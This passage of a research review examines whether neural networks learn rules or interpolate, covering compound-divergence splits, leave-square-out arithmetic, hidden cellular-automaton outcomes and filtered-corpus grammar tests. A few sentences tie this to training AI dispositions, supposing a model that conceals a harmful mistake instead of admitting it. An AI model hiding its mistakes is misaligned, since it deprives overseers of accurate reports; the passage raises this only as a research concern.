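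Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions could be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each verb, name and question form is equally common in both sets, but the test questions combine them in new ways.

To measure the difference, let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient is

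C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

C_α equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common. The divergence is 1 − C_α. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds they use α = 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs.

A small example shows the effect of the exponent. Suppose there are two question forms, "who" and "did", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce".

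| Compound | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| who + direct | 45% | 5% |
| did + produce | 45% | 5% |
| who + produce | 5% | 45% |
| did + direct | 5% | 45% |

Each form and each verb appears in half of the questions in both sets, so the atom divergence is zero. For the compounds,

C₀.₁ = 2(0.45^0.1 · 0.05^0.9) + 2(0.05^0.1 · 0.45^0.9) ≈ 2(0.062) + 2(0.361) ≈ 0.85

which gives a divergence of only 0.15, even though the main test compounds are nine times rarer in training. With an exponent of 0.5, the divergence would be 0.40. If the training set instead contained only the first two compounds and the test set only the last two, every term in the sum would include a zero and the divergence would be 1. The atoms would still match perfectly. The small exponent fits Dasgupta and colleagues' finding that a few examples of the missing combination can hide an exemplar bias.

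Keysers and colleagues applied the method to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions paired with the database queries that answer them. Many of the questions are about films. A program generated each question by applying some of 443 rules and recorded which ones it used. The rules are the atoms, and the ways they fit together are the compounds. A second program then built the training and test sets one question at a time, raising the compound divergence to about 0.7 while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

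Three types of network scored 97% to 99% on a random split of CFQ, but 15% to 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. Across splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy well (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), while the difference in length between training and test examples predicted it poorly (R² of 0.11 to 0.22).

One of the test questions was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for film titles. The training set had 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs and one object, and 909 with one verb and two objects, but none with two verbs and two objects. This gap is well chosen because both simpler patterns were common in training. The network's query omitted the editing of M1.

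A structured split can differ less from a random one than it seems to. One older method groups questions by the pattern of their database query and keeps the test patterns out of training. On CFQ, this produced a compound divergence of 0.008, barely above the 0.000 of a random split. Each complete test pattern was new, but nearly all the smaller combinations inside it had appeared in training.

A disadvantage of splitting by calculation is that the removed material has no description. Keysers and colleagues compared 20 random training questions with 20 random test questions and could not easily tell the two sets apart. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, and they prefer to test combinations that never occur in training. Compound divergence is useful for comparing how demanding two splits are, but an experimenter who wants to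 know what a model failed to learn needs to remove a class that can be named. Atom divergence can also be calculated for a split that removes a named class, to check whether the parts of that class are about as common in training as in the test. By this measure SCAN's "jump" split is flawed, with an atom divergence of 0.08, because "jump" is in every test command but only one training command.

The calculation is easiest when a program generated the data. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends it to datasets that were not generated from a grammar, with the looser requirement that every atom appear in training at least once. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) also treats generalization as depending on how parts and their combinations are distributed, and relates performance to entropy, a measure of how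 evenly a distribution is spread.

Keysers and colleagues also recommend tuning a network's settings on a random split. Researchers usually choose the network's size, learning rate and other settings by trying several and keeping those that score best on a validation set. If that set resembles the held-out class, choosing settings this way gives the model information about the class.

### Where the scores stand

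The scores so far come from small networks trained from scratch on one dataset, and they are now out of date. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reduced the error on several of these tests to less than 1% by changing how they trained an ordinary transformer. They used meta-learning, in which a model trains on a long series of small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Each task had its own word meanings and a few examples in the model's context. The examples might show what "jump", "jump twice" and "skip" mean, and the model would have to carry out "skip twice". Because the meanings kept changing, the model could not succeed by memorizing them.

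Shuffling the meanings of words of the same type produced the changing tasks for SCAN and COGS. Error rates were low on SCAN's "jump" split and the lexical gaps in COGS, but not on new sentence structures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* likewise reports that a network can learn to generalize compositionally from its context even when ordinary learning in its weights fails to do so. Large language models trained on text also show this ability, though it is less clear why.

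The 2023 study also tested 25 people, giving them 14 examples of an invented language and then ten new instructions. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. About a quarter of their errors came from translating each word into exactly one symbol. A learner that scores well below 100% on a held-out class may therefore still know the rule but apply it imperfectly.

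More recent work starts from pretrained language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate the correct outputs. They then used outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. In the table below, each range covers both models and, for reinforcement learning, two ways of scoring the answers.

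| Test | Best early network | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 21% | 12–18% | 18–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90% | 69–78% | 71–79% |
| COGS | 35% | 81–82% | 83–84% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 79–81% | 80–84% |

Most of the improvement on COGS and CFQ was already present after imitation training. It probably comes from pretraining, which may also have included the test words in other contexts. Reinforcement learning added a few points, mainly by changing which answer the models put first. When Fu and Liu gave Llama ten attempts at each command in the length split, it solved about 24% with either kind of training.

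After imitation alone, the models' wrong answers to the database questions contained more three-symbol sequences that were common in the training outputs than they did after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the models sometimes fell back on familiar fragments, as an interpolating learner would.

If the 21 COGS gaps count equally, a model that solves all 18 lexical gaps and none of the structural ones scores 85.7%, so an average of 84% is compatible with complete failure on new structures. The low "turn left" scores also show that training details matter, since Lake and Baroni had made that command a tenth of their much smaller network's training. Both pretrained models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of the leading models at the end of 2026.

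### When a high score is evidence of a learned rule

Many methods that add artificial training examples (data augmentation) or use specially designed architectures are nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS, as Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) note in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*. They object that augmentation probably means training larger models for longer, and that nobody has shown the special architectures to work beyond such benchmarks. Separately, whether these scores show that a model learned a rule depends on what the method supplied.

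Suppose a program augments SCAN by replacing "walk" with "jump" in existing commands and WALK with JUMP in their outputs, so that "walk twice" becomes "jump twice". The new examples are direct evidence about longer "jump" commands, so that class is no longer held out. The program applied the rule that verbs are interchangeable, and a network could pass the test by interpolating between the program's examples. An augmentation that recombines other words and never produces a longer "jump" command adds only indirect evidence, so a high score after it would show much more convincingly that the network learned the rule.

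A special architecture can supply the same rule without any new examples. Let τ be the operation that swaps "walk" with "jump" in commands and WALK with JUMP in outputs. If a network f satisfies f(τ(c)) = τ(f(c)) for every command c, then once it has learned "walk twice",

f(jump twice) = τ(f(walk twice)) = τ(WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

This symmetry guarantees success on an unseen verb, whereas the symmetry in Brugiapaglia and colleagues' networks guaranteed failure on unseen letters. In 2020, Kim and Linzen noted that a network with this kind of symmetry had solved all of SCAN's tests of new verbs, but that progress on the length split, which the symmetry does not address, was still minimal.

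A network like that does follow a rule about verbs, which may be enough for somebody who only needs correct outputs. But the designer supplied the rule, so the score is not evidence that ordinary training on ordinary data would teach it. Meta-learning is an intermediate case. Shuffling the verbs' meanings gives the network a substantial hint that verbs are interchangeable, but the network still has to learn from its training how to use that fact. Researchers should therefore use the same network without the added component as the control, and report which part of the rule that component contains.

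Katrapati and Shrivastava's own method solves part of the task outside the transformer. A program finds recurring templates in the training commands and replaces some words with numbered slots. The transformer works with the slots, and the program then puts the original words back. The method scored 47.8% on the "jump" split but only about 20% on "around right".

Testing a model on a class that its designers did not have in mind can show how much it has learned. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simple, well-tuned networks can do well with SCAN's new verb even when they cannot use their own previous outputs. The paper also tests networks on the reverse task, working out the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version, which suggests that some had found a solution specific to SCAN.

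Another way is to look inside the model. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) measured how well a predictor could infer the internal code for a phrase like "jump twice" from the codes of its parts. In small transformers trained with varying amounts of noise, the prediction error correlated with accuracy on new combinations (R² = 0.73), and training the networks to reduce this error improved that accuracy. However, they define the phrase's code as the average of its words' codes, which the predictor could compute whether or not the network had learned to combine the words. A low error is therefore not clear evidence that the network learned a rule.

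### Combinations that are new only on the surface

A held-out combination may also be easier than it looks. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026), a study of tasks in which a model applies a series of operations, argues that many positive results may be artifacts of benchmark design. An unseen combination can differ from the training data by an unknown amount. In SCAN, for instance, "turn opposite left" and "turn left twice" both mean LTURN LTURN. If one of them is held out, its wording is new at test time, but the same output is still in the training data.

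In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (September 2026), Qi, Ye and Bian argue more broadly that SCAN and COGS mostly require deduction, because the input already states what to combine and in what order. The benchmarks largely leave out abduction, which here means working out which actions would reach a goal. They also require little induction, which here means learning from examples how actions affect one another, since in SCAN the output for "jump" is the same whatever comes before it.

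To test all three, Qi and colleagues built a puzzle called TranSGrid. The model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows or columns, swap them with their neighbors, or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide an earlier one. The researchers trained seven small transformers on 30 million puzzles with solutions of one to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set, which was generated the same way but with solutions of up to 12 moves. It solved 55.3% of a set chosen to include many interacting moves, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set.

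Qi and colleagues then simplified the puzzle in two ways. When the moves acted on separate parts of the board, so that they hardly interacted, the largest model's score rose to 78.4%. When the model received every move except the last, its score rose to 65.3%. They conclude that either simplification reduces the puzzle to an ordinary held-out test. The results support this well for separating the moves. With the moves supplied, however, the score reached 78.4% only when any of eight answers could count as correct, and the model also had far less to write.

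The training puzzles contained interacting moves, so the experiment tests rare combinations more than missing ones. It is still a reason for caution in generalizing from SCAN to dispositions. A SCAN command like "jump twice" names the action, but a model that has made a serious mistake has to recognize from the situation that it should admit the mistake.

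## Choosing the size and shape of the gap: arithmetic and logic tasks

Arithmetic problems with two numbers lie on a grid, so an experimenter can easily measure how far a held-out case is from the nearest training case. The compositional benchmarks have no obvious measure of this distance. With arithmetic, the experimenter can also choose the size and position of the region to remove from the grid, then measure a model's accuracy at every point inside it.

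Hu and colleagues call their version of this method leave-square-out. Their square of 441 addition problems has its center at 50 + 50 and a side of 20, which makes 21 numbers each way because both ends count. For a problem a + b inside the square, the distance to the nearest remaining problem is

d = min(a − 39, 61 − a, b − 39, 61 − b)

so d is 1 for 40 + 47 and 11 for 50 + 50. GPT-2 easily solved the problems near the edge and failed on those in the middle, which left a "hole" in the map of its accuracy. Interpolation predicts this difference between edge and middle, and a learned rule does not.

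The hole also appeared in modular addition (where the answer is the remainder after division by 113), in base-9 addition, in the function a + 2b + 3 and in word problems about chickens and rabbits. It appeared wherever Hu and colleagues put the square, and remained when they extended the numbers to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion. Removing the square also makes the numbers from 40 to 60 about a fifth rarer in training, but the hole remained when Hu and colleagues repeated some problems to even this out.

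The size of the square made a large difference. With a side of 10, GPT-2 solved every held-out problem, but its score fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. Every problem in the smallest square is within six steps of a training problem, which is apparently close enough for interpolation. An experimenter who had tried only that square might have mistakenly concluded that GPT-2 had learned to add.

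Accuracy at each distance is therefore more informative than an average over the whole gap. Of the 441 problems in the square with a side of 20, 360 are also within six steps of a training problem. If distance were all that mattered, a model with perfect accuracy up to six steps would score at least 82% on the larger square. A lower score would mean that something else matters too, such as how many neighbors remain on each side.

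### When the gap removes a needed step

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit before answering, a technique known as a scratchpad. This greatly improved its scores on the larger squares, and the scores no longer fell much as the square grew. The remaining failures formed triangles. One triangle contains 47 + 48, which takes two steps:

7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

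4 + 4 + 1 = 9

The square removed from training contains every problem in which both numbers are in the forties. The model can still learn 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column of problems like 14 + 24, but it never sees 4 + 4 + 1 in training, because nothing is ever carried into the units column. The model solved 42 + 43, which has no carry, but failed on 47 + 48, which needs that step. A larger triangle contains 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1.

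Hu and colleagues conclude that the model recites steps it has seen and cannot extend them flexibly. But the held-out square removes parts of the procedure as well as combinations of parts. By their own definition, a model that follows a rule may memorize a finite set of parts. Column addition has 200 parts, two for each pair of digits, one with a carry and one without. The square removes four: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. Of the 441 held-out problems, 180 need one of these. A model that had learned column addition perfectly but memorized only the other 196 parts would fail on all 180.

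Whether 4 + 4 + 1 counts as a part depends on the procedure. Someone who treats a carry as "add one more" can get 9 from 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9, both of which are in training. GPT-2's failure is therefore evidence that it had not broken the step down that far, but only weak evidence of interpolation.

A smaller square around the same center avoids the problem. If its side is 10, training still includes 44 + 46, which uses the step 4 + 4 + 1, and each of the four steps occurs in at least 20 of the remaining problems. Even so, the scratchpad models did worse than the models that answered directly on squares of this size. So missing steps can't explain all of the scratchpad models' errors, although 20 examples may have been too few to learn a step.

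Before training, an experimenter can list the steps that the intended rule needs and check that each still occurs in the remaining data. The same check applies to dispositions. Suppose the experimenter holds out mistakes involving money, and those were the only cases in which the model had to contact somebody outside the conversation. If the trained model then fails to report such a mistake, it may never have learned how to contact anyone.

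*Assign and Add* (2026) tests two kinds of gap separately. A small transformer reads assignments such as "b = 17" and then has to add a variable to another variable or a number. The experimenters remove about 30% of the number pairs from training and also keep certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. Each gap has its own test set, so a failure can be traced to the missing pairs or the missing positions.

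### Larger models and longer training

GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, so Hu and colleagues also tried larger models. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion, from scratch on base-9 addition. It scored 30.2% in the held-out square, compared with 92% with a random split. When they raised the largest number to 699 (in decimal) and the side of the square to 140, the model reached 100% with a random split but still failed on a large part of the square.

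The model's errors in the larger square were systematic. In base 9, 400 + 400 is 800, but the model answered 500, and for 400 + 401 it answered 501. A missing step seems to explain this better than the cause Hu and colleagues give, which is that 400 and 388 are neighbors in base 9. The square runs from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contains every problem in which both numbers begin with 4, and 4 is the only leading digit for which that is true. Those were the problems the model usually got wrong. It could have learned 4 + 4 from the other columns, but did not apply it in the first. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) treats reusing one computation in different positions as a distinct way of generalizing, which a model can lack even if it generalizes well in other ways.

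The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, by contrast, had no clear hole after fine-tuning on base-9 addition. Its errors lay along diagonals both inside and outside the square. The hole returned when the experimenters replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. Pretraining had apparently helped only with ordinary digits, either through a leak or through biases that happened to suit them.

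Hu and colleagues add that the absence of a hole would not prove that the model follows a rule, since the model might depend on training cases other than the nearest ones. They are right, but this makes their hypothesis hard to refute unless someone specifies those cases in advance. The same model's accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit problems to 51% on six-digit ones, which is better evidence for their hypothesis.

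GPT-3.5, the largest model they tested, solved only 8.8% of three-digit base-9 addition problems before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a square of side 300 removed, 18.5% of all the problems, it scored 97.5% inside the square, against 99.98% with a random split. They take the difference, and the small area where the errors clustered, as a sign of case-based reasoning. The 97.5% seems more significant, because the center of the square is 151 steps from the nearest training problem, so the model can't have been copying close neighbors. It had probably adapted the decimal addition it learned in pretraining.

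A network might also find the rule only after very long training. Some networks begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training data, which researchers call grokking. Earlier work found that small transformers trained this way on modular addition represent numbers as angles and add the angles, which is a general method. Hu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on sums modulo 59 but removed a 16-by-16 square of sums from the training data. After 20,000 passes through the data, all five networks still had holes, although the same kind of network reaches 100% accuracy with a random split. Whether a network learns the general method seems to depend on which examples it sees as well as how many.

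### Giving the model the procedure

A scratchpad shows a model the result of each step but not the reason for it. Hu and colleagues therefore developed rule-following fine-tuning. The input includes a short program for adding two numbers, and the model learns to quote each line of the program before carrying it out. The training problems had up to five digits, and longer numbers were held out for testing. With this method, Llama-2-7B solved about 90% of nine-digit problems, compared with less than 40% after scratchpad training. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit problems. Its remaining errors were mostly slips, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

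Removing the program from the input made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the model no longer quoted the program's lines as it worked. The experimenters wrote out the procedure, so high scores here are evidence that a model can carry out a known procedure on longer inputs, but not that it could find that procedure from examples. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, extended the training to 88 tasks and found that models also became better at following rules in new tasks.

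GPT-2, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 were released between 2019 and 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) have since used leave-square-out to compare architectures in *FANformer*. They changed the transformer's attention mechanism, which controls how information moves between positions, by adding sines and cosines to its inputs. They then fine-tuned their model and OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer of about the same size, on modular addition and on a + 2b + 3. Both models solved nearly all the training problems. In the middle of the square, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the new model's showed no obvious drop. But sines and cosines repeat at regular intervals, as remainders do, so the architecture may supply part of the rule for modular addition.

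### A gap in which every neighbor is wrong

When a model succeeds in a gap in the addition grid, the result is always somewhat ambiguous, because drawing a straight line across the gap also gives the right answer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, by Andy Gray, uses a gap where guessing from similar cases gives the wrong answer. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change together in steps. A cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbors, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hides the outcome of one of them during training.

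Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct outcome is 1. Changing any single cell changes the outcome, so the other seven patterns divide as follows.

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

A similarity-based predictor lets the seven known patterns vote and gives closer patterns at least as much weight as distant ones. Let the weights at the three distances be w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, and count an outcome of 1 as +1 and an outcome of 0 as −1. The total is then

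−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

Because w₂ is never larger than w₁, the total is at most zero, which is a tie. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, it is −1.75, so the predictor answers 0. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian processes, common kernel methods and random forests. Gray also shows that the network's learned input codes don't help, because changing any one cell moves the code by the same distance.

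The proof doesn't cover similarity in the deeper layers of a trained network. In six successful networks, a random forest given the final layer's codes identified the hidden outcome 94% to 100% of the time, but the network had already done the computation by that layer.

### How later steps reveal the hidden outcome

Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict the next four rows from a random row of 101 cells. The training error excluded every cell whose outcome came from the hidden pattern. Those outcomes still affect later rows, as in this example, where the cells on either side are all 0.

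| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 ? 0 1 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 |

The question mark is the outcome of 111. In the last row, the third cell is the XOR of 1, 0 and the unknown value. That cell is 0, so the unknown value must be 1. The fourth and fifth cells also require it to be 1, and all three count toward the training error because their own patterns are not hidden. Gray found no such equations with one step, but with two steps there were about 31 for every 12.5 hidden cells, which was always enough to determine the hidden cells' values.

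Whether a network used this information varied greatly between runs. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all of them on patterns 010 and 101. Gray then trained networks on the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded on four of these patterns, but only three of ten did on 000 and four of ten on 111. Some of the failed networks had learned a different rule that was consistent with the visible cells. The equations assume that every hidden value is exactly 0 or 1, but the network passed on probabilities, which may have made such a rule possible.

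Gray compared ways of training on a second automaton, Rule D. Its patterns are five cells wide, so there are 32, and Gray hid eight. Rule D mixes XOR with other operations, and the proof about similarity does not apply to it. Always giving the most common outcome among the hidden patterns would score 62.5%.

| How the network was trained on Rule D | Accuracy on hidden cells | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
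| Several steps, passing on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Several steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

When the network passes on probabilities, training can use an error in a later row to directly adjust the earlier prediction that caused it. Rounding prevents this, so training has to rely on an approximation. On a third automaton, 10 of 60 runs with rounding still recovered patterns for which the three nearest neighbors give the wrong answer.

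The size of the gap also mattered here, but differently than in addition. On Rule D, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, and none did with 16. On another rule, all ten succeeded even with 24 hidden. The limit depends on how tightly the visible patterns constrain the hidden ones, so the number of hidden patterns is a poor measure of how hard a gap is.

### The same kind of gap without the signal

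In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) removed one of the four combinations from a two-bit XOR task and provided no later steps that could reveal it. In all five runs, an ordinary transformer scored 100% on the three remaining combinations and 0% on the missing one.

Writing the bits as +1 and −1 makes the reason clear. The intended rule is then the product x₁x₂, and the missing combination is the one in which both are −1. On the other three combinations,

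x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

so the sum fits the training data as well as the product does. On the missing combination the product is 1 and the sum is −3, which has the wrong sign.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, explain why a network would choose the sum. They write every rule as a combination of products of bits. If x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 in training, then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero there, and any function of the form

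f(x) + Δ(x)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

fits the data as well as the true rule f, whatever Δ is. They proved that several simple kinds of network choose the version that relies least on products of many bits, and found the same tendency in transformers.

In one of their examples, a network learns majority voting among three voters from data in which the first two never both vote no. The version it tends toward is

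(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

which is correct for all the training cases. When the first two voters both vote no, it comes to −1 + 2x₃, so the third voter decides the result. The network then gets the majority wrong whenever the third voter votes yes. It has learned a definite rule, just not the intended one.

This account does not describe every transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) trained a transformer to answer 1 only if all 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were irrelevant during training, so the simplest function in Abbe and colleagues' sense ignores them. The transformer still scored 100% when the only zeros were among those five. The paper argues that transformers tend to learn rules that they can carry out with a short program, and checking every bit in the same way takes a shorter program than checking only some. Marcus's networks failed in a similar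 situation, but they had separate connections for each digit, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

Ma and colleagues got their transformer to solve the missing XOR combination in all five runs by adding a mask that encouraged attention between the two relevant bits. Setting the network's starting weights to produce the same attention pattern did not help, because training erased the pattern. The mask supplies information about which bits belong together, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that for many tasks nobody would know this in advance.

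### Holding out pairs of operators

Gray's second experiment is closer to ordinary language-model training, though it involves no automaton or proof. It uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, including XOR, AND, OR and shifting the binary digits left or right. The model receives numbers a, b, c and d. Applying one operation to a and b, then a second to that result and c, gives d. The model has to identify both operations and use them in a worked calculation that includes another number. Training leaves out one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations.

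*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* proposes counting a combination as new only if no training combination produces the same mapping from inputs to outputs. This test meets that standard because no two of the 49 pairs compute the same function.

Gray held out each pair in turn, with three runs for each. The transformers averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, and averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%, and nearest neighbors scored zero on every pair. The transformers did worst on pairs of similar operations, such as OR followed by AND. When Gray trained them to name the operations without writing out the calculation, their accuracy on four pairs studied in detail fell to between about a fifth and three fifths of its former level.

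The training data contained enough information to do much better. A program that worked out each operation's table from the training examples, and then tried every pair, scored over 99% on the seven pairs for which Gray reports its results. The transformers did more than interpolate between inputs, but they were far from applying the operations independently of how they had been combined in training.

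### Why the addition and XOR results are compatible

GPT-2 could not add 50 and 50, yet a smaller network could recover a hidden XOR outcome that all its nearest neighbors contradict. The main difference is whether a wrong answer in the gap increases the training error. With leave-square-out, GPT-2 can give any answer to 50 + 50 without affecting its error on the other 9,559 problems. The remaining data favor ordinary addition, but only the model's inductive bias can make it extend that rule into the square. In the automaton, a wrong outcome for 111 causes errors in later cells, which training then corrects. Ma and colleagues' two-bit task has no such correction, and their ordinary transformers failed.

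Training for a disposition is usually more like the addition experiment. When the training cases involve only harmless mistakes, a model that would conceal a harmful mistake has no higher training error than one that would admit it, unless some of those cases depend on how the model would handle a harmful one.

The two results also support different kinds of claim. Gray wanted to show that a transformer can recover a rule it was never directly taught, and a few successful runs are enough for that. Showing that a transformer can't do something takes many failed runs, and even then the conclusion holds only for that kind of training. If one run in ten succeeds, as in Gray's shorter XOR training, five runs will all fail 59% of the time. Hu and colleagues' grokking check and Ma and colleagues' XOR test each used five runs. Zero successes in five runs is statistically compatible with a true success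 rate as high as 45%.

Stopping training too early can be equally misleading. In Gray's XOR runs, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. On four of the eight patterns, no run had succeeded after 50 passes, but every run had succeeded after 220.

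## Filtering a construction out of a pretraining corpus

To remove a class of examples from ordinary text, an experimenter first has to find them, whereas every addition problem in a class can be listed in advance. Most research of this kind concerns grammar, where linguists have already defined many classes precisely enough for a program to recognize them.

The experimenter defines a grammatical construction and runs the corpus through a parser, which labels the grammatical relations in each sentence. A second program deletes every sentence that contains the construction. The experimenter then trains a model from random starting weights on the remaining text and tests it on sentences that contain the construction. The control is the same model trained on the unfiltered text. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 15 constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows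 that Language Models can Generalize*.

One of their filters removes subjects that contain a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights". An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, so "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" is correct and "A sketch of lights don't appear" is not. The filter looks for this chain in the parser's output:

verb → noun as its subject → second noun modifying the first → preposition

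Deleting every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject removed 18.5% of the corpus. Sentences with plain subjects like "The sketch" stayed in, as did sentences like "She bought a sketch of lights", where the phrase modifies the object. A learner can therefore still discover that nouns take prepositional phrases and that verbs agree with the main noun. COGS leaves a similar gap by holding out sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

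The test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in what makes one of them ungrammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Because a language model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, the shared opening cancels out:

log P(correct) − log P(incorrect) = log P(doesn't appear | A sketch of lights) − log P(don't appear | A sketch of lights)

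A model that has never seen "of" after a subject noun will probably give the whole opening a low probability, just as Elman's network came to give "boy" a low probability as an object. This affects both sentences equally, so it cancels out and makes the test fairer. The pair also distinguishes the correct rule from a simpler one, that verbs agree with the nearest noun. "Lights" is plural, so a model that used the simpler rule would always choose "don't" and score 0%, while guessing would score 50%.

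### The effect of 15 filters

Patil and colleagues used 3.05 million sentences of English Wikipedia, or 83 million words and punctuation marks. They trained transformers with 67 million parameters and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, with 68 million. They trained each architecture five times on the full corpus and five times on each filtered one, for a total of 160 models. They cut every corpus to 2.4 million sentences so that all models trained on the same number. The minimal pairs came from BLiMP, a public benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs.

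Average accuracy on the pairs that a filter targeted fell by 4.6 percentage points for the transformers, to 68.8%, and by 5.4 points for the LSTMs, to 66.7%. Since guessing scores 50%, the transformers lost roughly a fifth of their advantage over guessing, and the LSTMs roughly a quarter. The results varied widely between filters.

| Minimal pair | Transformer, full → filtered | LSTM, full → filtered |
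|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear. | 82% → 74% | 81% → 58% |
| Only/Even Bill would ever complain. | 92% → 63% | 98% → 92% |
| Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne. | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The LSTMs lost most of their advantage on subjects with prepositional phrases, and the transformers lost most of theirs on "ever" after "only". Neither architecture did significantly better overall, although the transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text.

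A model's accuracy can stay the same while its preference for the correct sentence weakens. On pairs like the one about Tara, the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to less than 5. The models still gave the correct sentence the higher probability every time, but only because the original margin was large. Experimenters should therefore report the margin as well as the accuracy.

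A small drop is also uninformative if the control model never learned the construction. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of the same design on the same full corpus. The models got only 31% of pairs like "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join" right, so there was no knowledge to remove by filtering out such questions.

### "A beautiful five days"

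These results show that models can learn from indirect evidence, but not which sentences supply it. Misra and Mahowald investigated this for phrases like "a beautiful five days" in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). The construction is odd because "a" normally goes with singular nouns and numbers normally come before adjectives.

The researchers trained transformers on BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, which is roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. The construction occurred 2,448 times in 11.5 million utterances, or in about 0.02% of them. After deleting those utterances, the researchers repeated others to keep the amount of text the same.

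The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To get one right, a model had to score it higher than each of four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", these were "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained with the construction were right about 70% of the time, and models trained without it were right 47% of the time.

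Misra and Mahowald also tested whether any unusual word order would have been about as easy to learn. They replaced every instance of the construction in training with a scrambled version like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on new scrambled phrases, which was lower than other models scored on the real construction without having seen any examples of it. The rest of the corpus must therefore have supported the real order.

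Misra and Mahowald then looked for that support by deleting related constructions as well. They measured the effect with a score for each acceptable phrase:

score = (1/n) · log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P₀(phrase)]

Here n is the length of the phrase and P₀ is its probability based only on how common its words are. Dividing by P₀ keeps a phrase from scoring badly just because the filter made its words rarer.

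| Removed along with "a beautiful five days" | Example | Number removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after "the" and similar words | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 | large drop |
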